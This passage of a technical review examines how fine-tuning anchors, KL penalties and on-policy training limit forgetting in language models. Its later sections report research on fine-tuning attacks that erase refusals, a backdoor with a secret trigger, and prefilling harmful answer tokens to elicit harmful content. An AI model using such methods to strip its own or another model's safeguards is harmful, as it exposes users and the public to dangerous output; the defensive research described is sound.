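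### A weaker link in other language models

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) independently ran a similar comparison. They trained four Llama and Qwen chat models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle, and measured the average drop on other tasks, including two safety tests. The models trained with reinforcement learning again forgot less. For example, when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on general knowledge, SFT raised its score by 11 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 38.5, while GRPO raised its score by 15 without lowering that average.

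Forward KL predicted forgetting less well in these runs. Its correlation with forgetting across all models, methods and tasks was 0.52, so a straight line would account for about 27% of the variation. The results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct include cases where forward KL fails to predict forgetting.

| Task | Training | Forward KL from the start | Average drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | SFT on its own correct answers | 3.0 | 14.0 |
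| General knowledge | SFT on a larger model's answers | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| General knowledge | GRPO | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Arithmetic puzzle | SFT on its own correct answers | 896.1 | 19.5 |
| Arithmetic puzzle | SFT on a larger model's answers | 846.6 | 29.5 |
| Arithmetic puzzle | GRPO | 34.9 | 0.9 |

Within each task, GRPO has both the smallest KL and the smallest drop. Between the two kinds of SFT, however, the run with the larger KL forgot less in both tasks here, and in four of the six comparisons that Chen and colleagues report for their two smallest models. The link is weaker still across tasks. GRPO on the puzzle had nearly twelve times the KL of SFT on the model's own general-knowledge answers, but it lost less than a point, while the SFT run lost 14. Some of this may come from how KL was measured. The values are in the hundreds, which suggests that they are sums over whole answers and so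 grow with answer length, and Chen and colleagues estimated each from only 100 examples.

They attribute the difference between methods to on-policy training. Removing GRPO's KL penalty barely changed the trade-off between learning and forgetting, except in Llama models learning to follow instructions. REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that doesn't score answers against each other as GRPO does, learned less but also forgot little. SFT on answers the model had written before training still caused severe forgetting, but SFT on new answers generated by the current model at the start of each pass caused little or none.

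Shenfeld and colleagues reached the same conclusion by comparing four methods on the chemistry task. Two were on-policy, meaning they trained on the model's own current answers. One of these used only correct answers, and the other also lowered the probability of wrong ones. The remaining two trained on outside answers, again with and without wrong ones. Both on-policy methods forgot less and stayed closer in KL, so learning from wrong answers was not what protected old abilities. Both papers therefore find that on-policy training reduces forgetting, though they disagree about how accurately KL measures it.

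Luo and colleagues' results on harder tasks show that forgetting can be reduced without being eliminated, and Kumar and colleagues found that an average score can hide a collapse on a single benchmark. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracks individual problems and reports that models lose the ability to solve some that they had solved before or during GRPO training and do not regain it, though replaying earlier successful answers helps.

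### Why on-policy training stays close

Shenfeld and colleagues support their account with a theorem. Take one prompt with finitely many answers, each right or wrong, and let $S$ be the set of right ones. Sample from the current policy $p$ and keep only the right answers. What remains is $p(\cdot \mid S)$, the policy restricted to $S$ and rescaled. For any distribution $q$ that is always right,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid S)) - \ln p(S)$$

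The last term does not depend on $q$, so $p(\cdot \mid S)$ is the closest always-right distribution in reverse KL. A policy-gradient update moves the network towards it, and the network then produces new samples. According to the theorem, repeating these two steps leads to the policy closest to the starting one among the always-right policies the network can represent.

The proof assumes that the representable policies form an exponential family. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that this is generally not true of neural networks. The proof also requires that the family include a policy that is always right, and that every policy in it give every answer some probability (full support). Taken literally, these two conditions conflict whenever a wrong answer exists, because an always-right policy would give that answer zero probability, so the result can only describe a limit.

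A further condition is that each round fits the network to the filtered samples completely, or with errors that add up to a finite total. Real training takes small steps, which can change the final policy. Suppose a wrong answer A has probability 0.5 and two right answers, B and C, have 0.4 and 0.1. The closest always-right policy gives B 80% and C 20%. But if each answer has one adjustable score and training follows the exact gradient in tiny steps, B's score grows faster than C's. By the time accuracy reaches 99%, B has about 96% and C about 3%, and C's share keeps shrinking towards zero. The reverse KL from the starting policy is 0.69 nats for the closest policy, 0.92 for always answering B and 2.30 for always answering C. Policy gradient therefore does not reach the minimum in this example, but it ends much nearer to it than SFT would if every example answer were C.

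The formula also shows that learning the new skill requires some movement. A model that starts with a success rate of 1% must move at least $-\ln 0.01 = 4.6$ nats to always be right, while one that starts at 50% needs only 0.69. KL on the new task counts both this required movement and any avoidable movement, which may partly explain why GRPO moved so far on the arithmetic puzzle but forgot so little.

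### Old and new behaviour as two humps

The theorem does not address old tasks. For those, Chen and colleagues picture each answer as a point on a line, with old behaviour as one bell curve and the new task as another some distance away. The ideal result covers both curves. In this picture, SFT minimises forward KL and reinforcement learning minimises reverse KL, both measured against the training target instead of the anchor.

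In simulation, whether forward or reverse KL led to less forgetting depended on the shape of the model. When the model was a single bell curve that had to stretch or move, it lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old behaviour under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL while learning the new task. One might expect this, because forward KL heavily penalises missing anything the target contains. When the model had two bell curves, as a language model with many behaviours arguably does, the result reversed. Training with forward KL took probability from the old curve and lost 0.12 of the overlap, while training with reverse KL moved the spare curve to the new task and left the old one almost intact. When the new task was much further away, the model began to forget under reverse KL as well.

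*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* turns this picture into theorems. Let the model give a share $\beta$ of its probability to old behaviour and $1-\beta$ to new behaviour, and suppose it already has a perfect copy of each. SFT sees only new data. If the two behaviours never produce the same output, its loss is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{model}) = -\ln(1-\beta)$$

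Suppose a model gives old behaviour a share $\beta$ of its outputs and is fine-tuned only on new behaviour that barely overlaps with the old. The forward KL from the new data to the model is then about 1.39 nats at $\beta = 0.75$, 0.69 at $\beta = 0.5$ and zero only at $\beta = 0$, so training removes the old behaviour entirely even if the model represents it perfectly. Reverse KL towards a target that gives old behaviour a share $\alpha$ is lowest at $\beta = \alpha$, so the old behaviour keeps its share. The gradient that could distort the old behaviour's distribution also shrinks as the old and new distributions move apart. At a separation of $\delta$ standard deviations it shrinks by a factor of $e^{-\delta^2/8}$, which is 0.14 at four standard deviations and 0.0003 at eight.

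However, in this comparison the target for reinforcement learning already includes the old behaviour, while the target for SFT does not. The same paper proves that if a fraction $\lambda$ of the SFT data is old, SFT keeps exactly that share. Much of the difference therefore comes from what the target contains rather than from the direction of KL. The comparison also leaves out prompts. Old and new tasks usually come with different prompts, and a language model forgets because those prompts rely on the same weights. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) comes closer to this setting with a simple linear classifier. It shows that even correct demonstrations can disturb earlier predictions when training also fits the demonstrator's style, which matches the harm from arbitrary labels in ParityMNIST.

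### Tests on other models in 2026

The most direct attempt at replication, *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026), gave mixed results. The study trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on invented news articles or biomedical documents, using several fine-tuning methods, and correlated KL on the training domain with losses in instruction following and mathematics. For news, all four correlations were positive, from 0.22 to 0.54. For biomedical text, three of the four were negative, down to −0.55. None of the eight is close to an R² of 0.96, though each comparison included so few methods that chance could easily produce correlations of this size. The biomedical training also caused less forgetting, which left less to predict.

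A single distance also cannot predict which ability will decline. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that a better predictor was how much each ability had improved between the base model and the instruction-tuned one. The abilities that had improved most then declined most, with correlations across tasks of 0.83, 0.98, 0.94 and 0.56 in four models.

Hidden states predict forgetting better in some newer studies than they did in ParityMNIST. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned an image model 48 times and ranked the runs by how much accuracy they kept on other images. Ignoring sign, the rank correlation with retained accuracy was 0.96 for CKA on the new task's images, 0.92 for movement of the final features, and 0.84 for weight change. The uncertainty intervals are too wide to rank the three measures, and Xia did not test output KL. The runs also differed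 widely in learning rate. A higher rate moves a model further and makes it forget more, so almost any measure of movement would correlate with forgetting across these runs. Weight change was a poor guide when the runs also differed in which layers were trained. Training only the last block at a high learning rate changed the weights more than training the whole network at a lower rate, but it kept 84% of the original accuracy on other images, while the whole-network run kept 22%.

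The inputs on which distance is measured can matter more than the space in which it is measured. In *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, Wu (2026) taught a language model seven tasks in sequence, either by training one LoRA adapter throughout or by changing only a lookup table for short word sequences. The hidden states for general mathematics text moved by 97% of their original size with LoRA and by 26% with the table, yet the model forgot the seven tasks to a similar degree with both methods. Forgetting instead tracked how far the hidden states for each task's own inputs had moved since the model learned that task (rank correlation 0.85, and 0.71 in a test on Llama 3 8B).

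But even distance on old inputs can mislead. Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured forward KL on the retention tasks themselves and found that their reinforcement learning model had moved further than the SFT model but retained more. The relationship between distance and forgetting may also depend on the training method. In *DLLM-JEPA* (2026), the correlation between drift and forgetting was 0.94 with standard training and 0.75 with a new training objective, but with ten runs of each, the difference could be due to chance.

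### Predicting forgetting and preventing it

A distance that predicts forgetting across runs may not be the best one to penalise. Suppose a model has two weights, $u$ and $v$, which both start at 0. Its score on a new task is $u + v$, its score on an old task is $v$, and the target for the new score is 2. Gradient descent raises both weights equally and ends at $(1, 1)$. Throughout training, the old score changes half as much as the new one, so distance on the new task predicts forgetting perfectly across runs of different lengths. But penalising that distance only makes training stop earlier, for instance at $(0.5, 0.5)$, which halves both learning and forgetting. Penalising changes to the old score instead leads to $(2, 0)$, where the model has fully learned the new task without forgetting the old one.

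A penalty on the new task can do better than this when several solutions earn the same reward and one is closer to the starting model, as in ParityMNIST. Reinforcement learning already tends to find the closer solutions, which may be why the KL penalty added so little in Chen and colleagues' experiments. SFT has more to gain from a penalty, but the results are inconsistent. When Padmanabhan and colleagues added a KL penalty to training on the news articles, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct lost 1 point in mathematics instead of 13, but gained only 11 points on the news instead of 18. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still lost 22 points in mathematics, compared with 25 without the penalty. Llama ended up slightly worse at following instructions with the penalty than without it.

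A different use of KL, in a method called DiSC, worked better. A frozen copy of the starting model is given the earlier part of a document and predicts the next sentence. The model in training is trained to match those predictions without being given the earlier part, by minimising forward KL from the copy. The copy's predictions contain the new information, so staying close to them no longer conflicts with learning. Among learning rates that kept the main losses to about 5 points, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 44% on questions about the news with DiSC and 36% with plain fine-tuning.

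The mathematical guarantees are another reason to measure KL on old tasks. *TMS* (2026) proves a bound similar to Luo and colleagues', but with reverse KL. Neither bound guarantees anything about old prompts if the developer measures KL only on new ones. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) needs a general link between KL and the forgetting of earlier tasks, but it assumes this link instead of proving it.

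## On which inputs should the distance be measured?

A penalty measured on a set of anchor inputs may not fully protect behaviour on other inputs. The degree of protection depends on what the anchor inputs have in common with the behaviour the developer wants to keep.

### From task prompts to pretraining text

The usual KL term in reinforcement learning measures distance on the new task's own prompts. This choice takes the least extra compute because training already runs the model on them. When the task is mathematics, the term directly limits how the model's solutions change, but it affects answers about photographs only through shared weights. It also penalizes change on the same prompts whose answers training is meant to change.

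Measuring the distance on stored data from earlier tasks covers the inputs where forgetting would happen. In a small test by Kumar and colleagues, a network's accuracy on clothing pictures fell from 88.7% to 16.7% after reinforcement learning on handwritten digits. When the network was also trained to match its original outputs on stored clothing pictures, its accuracy on clothing stayed at 86.6%. But a language model has too many abilities for a developer to store examples of each. Kumar and colleagues argue that nobody can know in advance which ability a training run will damage, so only a sample of nearly everything in pretraining would be sure to cover it.

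PPO-ptx, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2022, comes close to that coverage by adding the ordinary next-token loss on pretraining text to the reinforcement learning objective. This loss equals a constant plus KL(text ‖ model), so it pulls the model towards the text, whereas an anchor penalty pulls it towards an earlier model. An instruction-tuned model is therefore penalised from the first step for predicting web text less well than it might, while a penalty for diverging from the anchor's predictions on the same text would start at zero. Kumar and colleagues call the method effective but note that it needs complex machinery to stream the data during training. Raw text contains few requests followed by refusals, so the method probably protects knowledge better than behaviour learned in safety training.

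A developer who cares mainly about safe behaviour can measure the distance on inputs that elicit it. Dark experience replay does this with stored dangerous requests, and other methods measure KL on a small alignment dataset. These inputs don't protect the model's ordinary abilities, so it makes sense to add ordinary requests. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) did this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* when they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse more robustly. Part of their training data paired everyday instructions with answers the original model had written, and training on these pairs works like a forward KL penalty. The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

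All these options are based on the assumption that anchor inputs should resemble the behaviour they protect. Kumar and colleagues tested it with text that has no content.

### Losses that an average hides

They trained Qwen3-VL-Instruct models, which handle images and text, on one of three tasks from Luo and colleagues' benchmark: route-finding, medical images or puzzles. They then tested each model on ten other benchmarks, covering scientific and mathematical figures, photographs, charts, documents and counting.

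After GRPO training on route-finding, the 2-billion-parameter model's scores on these benchmarks rose by an average of 0.4%. However, its object-counting score fell from 82.5 to 49.1, a relative loss of 40.5%, and its document-reading score fell by 13%. Gains of 14% to 26% on four other benchmarks offset these losses in the average.

To expose such cases, Kumar and colleagues propose the *worst-k curve*. They sort the relative changes from worst to best, $\Delta_{(1)} \le \Delta_{(2)} \le \dots$, and average the first $k$:

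$$\Delta_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\Delta_{(j)}$$

For the route-finding run, the curve starts at −40.5% for $k = 1$, rises to −27% at $k = 2$ and −21% at $k = 3$, and ends at the ordinary average of +0.4% at $k = 10$. The worst benchmarks may differ between methods, but the same rule applies to every method, and a benchmark fixed in advance could miss the ability that collapsed. The left end of the curve is sensitive to noise, because the counting score has a standard error of about 3.5 points and the lowest of ten noisy changes will usually be negative even if a model has forgotten nothing.

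Of the 68 runs that learned their task well enough to be included, 20 lost less than 5% on average across the benchmarks but more than 20% on their worst one. The largest drop under plain GRPO, 67.4% in counting, followed training on medical images. According to Kumar and colleagues' scores, all ten benchmarks fell in that run, by an average of about 36%, so the average would have revealed the damage, although they present the drop as a collapse hidden by a flat average. The trained model still wrote fluent, orderly reasoning, but when asked to count the waterlilies in a picture, it listed the three that the original model had listed and a fourth that was not there.

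### Random tokens as anchor inputs

The paper's method, *Content-Free Anchoring* (CFA), generates 1,280 gibberish sequences of 2,048 tokens each by sampling every token uniformly from the vocabulary, excluding the special tokens that mark chat turns. Before training, the starting model (which the paper calls the base model, although it has already had instruction training) processes each sequence once, and the software stores a summary of its next-token predictions. At each training step, the current model processes a small batch of the same sequences and is penalized for predictions that differ from the starting model's. All the information about what to preserve comes from the starting model's predictions.

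The penalty compares predictions through token embeddings. If $e_v$ is the list of $d$ numbers that represents token $v$ inside the model, the penalty at each position is

$$w\,\left\|\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_v \left(\pi(v)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)\right)e_v\right\|^2$$

This is the squared distance between the average embeddings that the two models predict, multiplied by a weight $w$. Suppose "large" has the embedding (1, 0), "big" (0.9, 0.1) and "tiny" (−1, 0). Apart from the constant $1/d$, moving half the probability from "large" to "big" adds 0.005 to the penalty, while moving it to "tiny" adds 1. KL divergence would be the same for both changes if the anchor gave "big" and "tiny" the same probability.

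The average embedding can also stay the same when the meaning changes. If "medium" sits at (0, 0), midway between "large" and "tiny", a model certain of "medium" and a model evenly split between the other two predict the same average embedding, so the penalty is zero. Many such changes must exist, because the vocabulary has about 152,000 tokens and the smallest model's embeddings have only 2,048 dimensions. Kumar and colleagues consider this useful because it tolerates paraphrase, but they accept that the penalty would not protect an ability that depends on fine distinctions between tokens.

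The weight $w$ is the variance of the starting model's log probabilities at that position, rescaled within each sequence. It is zero where the model gives one token all the probability or gives every token the same probability, and larger where a few plausible tokens have unequal probabilities. In the route-finding test at 2 billion parameters, the weighting mattered more than the embeddings. With random text as input, the worst loss on any of the ten benchmarks was as follows.

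| Distance | With weights | Without weights |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance | 3.5% | 11.6% |
| KL divergence | 5.8% | 14.5% |

The model trained with weighted KL also learned route-finding better, at 91.9% against 87.0%. These are single runs, but they suggest that a developer could use random text with an ordinary KL penalty and keep most of the benefit.

### How protection carries over to other inputs

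Kumar and colleagues use a *transfer coefficient* to explain how gibberish can protect the ability to count chairs. For a small change to the weights, they compare how much the model's outputs change on the ability's own inputs with how much they change on the anchor inputs. The coefficient is the largest ratio of the former to the latter, over all the directions in which training moves the weights. If the coefficient is 3, then for small changes, the drift on that ability is at most three times the drift on the anchor inputs. If some change affects the ability but not the outputs on the anchor inputs, the coefficient is infinite, and the model can forget without incurring any penalty.

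Suppose training can change two weights by $u$ and $v$. Counting depends on the first weight and drifts by $4u^2$, while translation depends on the second and drifts by $v^2$. A developer who thought only of counting has collected counting examples and measures a distance of $4u^2$ on them. On random text, the distance is $u^2 + v^2$.

| Ability | Coefficient with counting examples | Coefficient with random text |
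|---|---|---|
| Counting | 1 | 4 |
| Translation | infinite | 1 |

Real examples protect counting four times as tightly as random text does, but they do not protect translation at all. Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this asymmetry. If the distance measured on random text reflects every direction in which training moves the model, real content can improve on random text by at most a fixed factor (4 in the example). A developer can in principle compute this factor without any data from the protected abilities. There is no limit on how much worse real content can be if it misses one of those directions. The theorem does not guarantee that the factor is small, and nobody has computed it for a full-sized model.

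They also prove a limit on what a penalty on random text can do. Some of the movement in weights is a by-product of sampling noise or the way the optimiser scales its steps, and the penalty can remove it without hindering the new task. The new task needs the rest. If an old ability depends on those same directions, no penalty designed without information about that ability can protect it. The developer has to supply real examples of the ability, so that training can look for a solution that preserves it, or accept learning less of the new task. Abilities close to the new task are most at risk. Refusal would be one of them if a customer's dataset rewarded answering every request, which is a reason to use real safety prompts in that case.

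Kumar and colleagues checked the theory on a small artificial network with ten abilities, where they could compute the coefficients exactly. The coefficient ranked the accuracy losses well, with a rank correlation of 0.93, when they took the directions of movement from the training runs themselves. The correlation fell to about 0.64 when they estimated the directions before training. They also tested a harder version, where each ability used few input directions and some abilities overlapped strongly with the new task. In that version, measuring the distance on real examples gave a worst coefficient of 5.8 for the abilities those examples covered, compared with 24.7 for random inputs. For the abilities the examples did not cover, the worst coefficient was 88 with real examples and 9.4 with random inputs.

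### Random text against real content and task prompts

The main experiment compared these inputs on three tasks at three model sizes. The table gives each model's largest relative loss on any of the ten other benchmarks, calculated from the published scores. GSPO is the algorithm that Kumar and colleagues added CFA to. "Real content" uses the same penalty as CFA but on 1,280 images with text, chosen to span five kinds of ability.

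| Task and size | GSPO, no penalty | GRPO, KL on task prompts | Real content | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route-finding, 2B | 27.9% | 33.2% | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Route-finding, 4B | 3.4% | 6.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Route-finding, 8B | 22.6% | 14.2% | 12.1% | 3.1% |
| Medical images, 2B | 49.9% | 36.0% | 8.2% | 0.3% |
| Medical images, 4B | 36.0% | 16.8% | 13.6% | 3.6% |
| Medical images, 8B | 53.2% | 7.6% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
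| Puzzles, 2B | 39.8% | 28.4% | 20.2% | 9.1% |
| Puzzles, 4B | 38.9% | 7.8% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Puzzles, 8B | 38.9% | 9.6% | 7.1% | 4.4% |

With random tokens, the worst loss ranged from 0.1% to 9.1%, and several of these figures are within the benchmarks' noise. These models also learned the new tasks about as well as the others. EWC added to GSPO had a worst loss of 94.1%, in the run where document reading collapsed, even though its Fisher matrix came from the real content in the fourth column. Good anchor inputs are therefore not enough if the penalty uses them only once, to build an approximation that soon becomes inaccurate as training continues.

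The table's comparison with task prompts does not isolate the effect of the inputs, because the KL runs also differ from the CFA runs in algorithm and distance. Kumar and colleagues also tried only three KL strengths, up to $\beta = 0.01$, and kept whichever learned the new task best, which tends to favour weak penalties. They chose CFA's strength the same way. With a stronger KL penalty, the model might have forgotten less but also learned less of the new task.

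The comparison between real content and random tokens is more informative because only the inputs differ, though the random sequences supplied about four times as many usable tokens. In the 2B route-finding test, with roughly 0.65 million tokens each, the two had nearly equal worst losses, and real content did better over the three worst benchmarks. With about 1.3 million tokens each, random tokens had the smaller worst loss, at 8.6% against 13.3%. With 320, 640, 1,280 and 2,560 real examples, the worst losses were 9.3%, 25.5%, 14.1% and 13.3%, which suggests that single runs are noisy. Kumar and colleagues repeated only the 2B route-finding runs, using three random seeds. Based on the average scores, the worst losses were 3.8% for random tokens, 13.7% for real content and 33.2% for KL on task prompts.

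Results on six further benchmarks, again for the 2B route-finding models, fit the theory. The model trained with real content, which included documents but not diagrams, lost 0.9% in text recognition and 6.5% in understanding diagrams. The model trained with random tokens lost 7.4% in text recognition and nothing on diagrams. The gap was much larger on a test of locating items on a screen, partly because the model trained with real content had switched to long answers that ran into the length limit. Without that test, the two models were about equal overall on the new benchmarks.

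CFA also worked on two other vision-language models. On medical images, it cut GSPO's worst loss from 43.1% to 5.1% for InternVL3.5-1B and from 48.0% to 3.6% for Gemma 4 E2B. Added to SFT on Qwen3-VL-2B, it cut the worst loss from 78.8% to 18.9% by the published scores, although Kumar and colleagues give 9.1% instead of 18.9%. It made each training step 11% slower, compared with 37% for KL on task prompts, which has to run the reference model on new answers at every step.

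Text-only models had little loss for the method to prevent. In four of them, reinforcement learning on a single task lowered scores by at most 7.2% on any benchmark, and CFA reduced that loss to 1.7%. The large benefits thus come from models that handle images, none of which has more than 8 billion parameters. The random text never passes through the part of the model that processes images, so it cannot protect that part directly.

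The kind of random text also matters. In short runs of 100 steps on medical images, the counting score fell by 14.1 points with no penalty, by 1.7 with a penalty measured on uniform random tokens, and by 21.8 when the tokens were drawn from a flattened version of their natural frequencies. Kumar and colleagues warn that differences under about 10 points could be noise in these runs, so the flattened frequencies may be no worse than having no penalty. The 20-point gap between flattened and uniform tokens is too large to be noise by that standard, and it has no simple explanation, since the unflattened natural frequencies did well.

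None of these experiments tested whether CFA preserves safe behaviour. Refusals were checked only for GRPO without CFA. After training on school mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct refused 98.3% of harmful prompts, the same rate as before training. Random sequences contain no chat markers or requests, so they never put the model in a situation where it refuses. They would protect refusal only if the weight changes that weaken it also alter the model's predictions on random sequences.

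### Penalties that depend on the position of a token

A developer who has chosen the texts must still decide where in each one to compare the models. CFA gives more weight to positions where the starting model is uncertain. For refusals, there is an argument for concentrating on the first few tokens of the answer, based on experiments by Qi and colleagues on Llama 2 and Gemma models.

The KL divergence between aligned models and their base models, measured token by token along harmful answers, was large at the first few tokens and small afterwards, so safety training had mostly changed how answers begin. Making a base model start with a refusal had much the same effect as that training. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of dangerous requests, but to only 2.1% when its answer had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". Conversely, when the aligned chat model was given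 the first ten tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to produce harmful content in 51.5% of cases.

Fine-tuning attacks the same few tokens. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and after six gradient steps the share of harmful answers had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%, with the largest changes in probability at the start of the answer. They therefore designed a training loss that resists change most strongly there. It multiplies the usual gradient for each token of a training example by

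$$\frac{2}{1+\rho^{\beta_t}}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t)}$$

where $\beta_t$ sets the strength at position $t$. At the start of training $\rho = 1$, the factor is 1, and the model learns as usual. Suppose that training has raised the probability of "Sure" as a first word from 1% to 5%, so that $\rho = 5$. At $\beta_t = 2$ the factor is 0.08, and further learning at that position almost stops. At $\beta_t = 0.1$ it is 0.92, and learning continues nearly unhindered. Qi and colleagues used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

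The table gives the share of harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat after training on different data.

| Training data | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Constrained first tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 1.5% | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Examples of an always obedient assistant | 0% | 79.5% | 8.1% |
| Harmful answers after a secret trigger (tested with the trigger) | 1.7% | 90.9% | 10.9% |
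| Dialogue summaries | 1.5% | 23.4% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 1.5% | 15.4% | 3.2% |
| School mathematics | 1.5% | 3.3% | 2.0% |

The constraint cost little on summaries and database queries. In mathematics, accuracy was 37.4% instead of 41.7%, though Gemma showed no such loss.

The distance here is measured on the new task's own examples, yet it protected refusals of dangerous requests that were not in the data. In terms of the transfer coefficient, a weight change that alters how an answer to a harmless request begins probably also alters how answers to harmful requests begin, so the change shows up in the distance measured on harmless examples. Comparing only a few positions also leaves the rest of the answer free to change for the new task.

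The same restriction is also a weakness, because holding the first five tokens near the aligned model preserves a kind of safety that fails when someone other than the model writes those tokens. Qi and colleagues addressed this separately by training the chat model on refusals that begin partway through a harmful answer. After that training, starting the model's answer with ten harmful tokens led to harmful content in 2.9% of cases, down from 51.5%. Fixed positions may also suit newer models badly, since a model that reasons at length before answering may not reach its refusal until hundreds of tokens into its output.

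*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) chooses which tokens to constrain by their identity instead of their position. It compares the probabilities that an aligned model and its base model give each token in the vocabulary when they respond to harmful questions. It then takes the 50 tokens with the largest overall difference as "safety tokens" to constrain during fine-tuning. This list can cover a refusal anywhere in the answer. But it is based on the words one model uses to refuse, so a developer would have to make a new list for a model that refuses in different words.

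## Which model should serve as the anchor?

Many developers never choose an anchor, because their training software has a default. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) reports that when the user doesn't specify a reference model, common DPO tools freeze a copy of the model that training starts from. In that study's own runs, DPO after SFT therefore used the SFT model as its anchor, and skipping SFT to apply DPO directly to Llama-3.1-8B also changed the anchor to that base model.

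### What each anchor would preserve

The main reason to use the base model as the anchor is that its outputs are more varied. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that pretrained models give diverse answers and that SFT tends to narrow them. Later stages appear to narrow them further. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) compares fiction written by one model family at each stage from the base model through SFT, DPO and RLVR, and reports that post-training narrows the range of themes, emotions and styles. It also cites a 2025 comparison by West and Potts, in which base models beat their aligned versions at tasks that call for unpredictable output.

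However, *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) describes base models' text as diverse but poor, and aligned models' text as good but repetitive. A base model also tends to continue a question instead of answering it, so on chat prompts a base anchor penalizes the fine-tuned model for answering.

An SFT anchor preserves that habit, along with the style and format of the example answers. It preserves refusals only if the examples included enough of them. An aligned anchor preserves refusals and whatever honesty the safety training achieved, but also any needless refusals and any lack of variety in the answers.

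| Anchor | Would help preserve | Would also preserve | What experiments have tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Variety of text and style | Toxic text, false claims, a low refusal rate | That base models are more varied, but hardly whether a base anchor passes this on |
| SFT model | Following instructions, answering style | Gaps in safety, some loss of variety | Instruction following after preference training, with and without this anchor |
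| Aligned model | Refusals, honesty | Needless refusals, similar answers | Refusals, compared with having no anchor; honesty much less |

Few studies directly compare base and aligned anchors on safety or variety, and the available evidence covers one anchor at a time. Qi and colleagues protected refusals by keeping the first few tokens close to an aligned model, but they did not try a base anchor. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) used a KL penalty towards what it calls the base model. Its accuracy scores in mathematics and medicine held up better across penalty strengths than when an extra SFT loss replaced the penalty, but those scores don't measure variety or safety. A clean test would train one aligned model twice on the same data, changing only the anchor, and measure both refusals and variety.

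An anchor also may not pass on much of its variety to the fine-tuned model. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) cites several studies in which RLHF made answers substantially less diverse despite a KL penalty.

### A base anchor pulls against refusal

Suppose an aligned model refuses a harmful prompt 99% of the time and its base model refuses 5% of the time. If further training leaves the refusal rate at 99%, the reverse KL from the aligned anchor is zero. From the base anchor it is

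$$0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.05} + 0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.95} = 2.956 - 0.046 = 2.91 \text{ nats}$$

| Trained model refuses | Penalty with aligned anchor | Penalty with base anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0 | 2.91 |
| 50% | 1.61 | 0.83 |
| 5% | 4.18 | 0 |

With a base anchor, the model can reduce its penalty by refusing less. If the reward is the same for refusing and complying, the best policy matches the anchor and refuses 5% of the time. To keep refusals at 99%, the reward for refusing has to exceed the reward for complying by $7.54\beta$, which is 0.75 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.04 at $\beta = 0.005$. The aligned anchor keeps refusals at 99% without any difference in reward.

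At first, the penalty pulls the model only weakly toward the anchor. At a 99% refusal rate, the penalty falls by 0.07 nats for each unit drop in the log-odds of refusal, compared with 0.81 nats at a 65% refusal rate. A short test run could therefore show almost no loss of refusals even though a longer run would show a large loss.

The pull toward the anchor acts directly only on the anchor inputs. It becomes a serious problem when a developer tries to protect refusals by adding harmful requests to those inputs but keeps the base model as the anchor.

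### An anchor preserves its own faults

The same arithmetic penalizes a fine-tuned model for correcting an aligned anchor's faults. If the anchor refuses a harmless question about killing a computer process 30% of the time, a model that stops refusing it incurs a penalty. Base models have different faults. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), they indiscriminately reproduce the patterns in their training data, including misinformation and toxicity.

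In DPO, the anchor's faults can be seen pair by pair. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call a pair pessimistic if the anchor gives the rejected answer a higher probability than the preferred one. Let $\Delta$ be the trained model's log probability for the preferred answer minus that for the rejected one, and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ the same difference for the anchor. DPO multiplies the gradient for each pair by

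$$\sigma\left(-\beta(\Delta - \Delta_{\text{ref}})\right)$$

If $\beta = 1$ and the anchor makes the rejected answer 20 times as likely as the preferred one, then $\Delta_{\text{ref}} \approx -3$, and the factor is 0.5 at the start of training. When training has reduced the ratio to 2.7, $\Delta \approx -1$ and the factor is 0.12. Learning has then slowed sharply, even though the model still makes the rejected answer more likely than the preferred one.

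Anchors often misrank pairs, giving the rejected answer a higher probability than the preferred one. Yuan and colleagues computed $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ on UltraFeedback, a public set of compared answers, for a base model, an SFT model and a preference-trained model, all derived from Llama 3 8B. The stronger anchors misranked fewer pairs, but even the preference-trained one misranked about 45%. Longer answers tend to have lower total probability, so length may explain some of these misrankings.

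Their method, HyPO, replaces $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ with zero wherever it is negative. In the example, this raises the factor from 0.12 to 0.73. In their instruction-following tests, HyPO achieved an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO. *Keep the Best, Forget the REST* instead deals with a badly matched anchor by filtering out the most ambiguous pairs.

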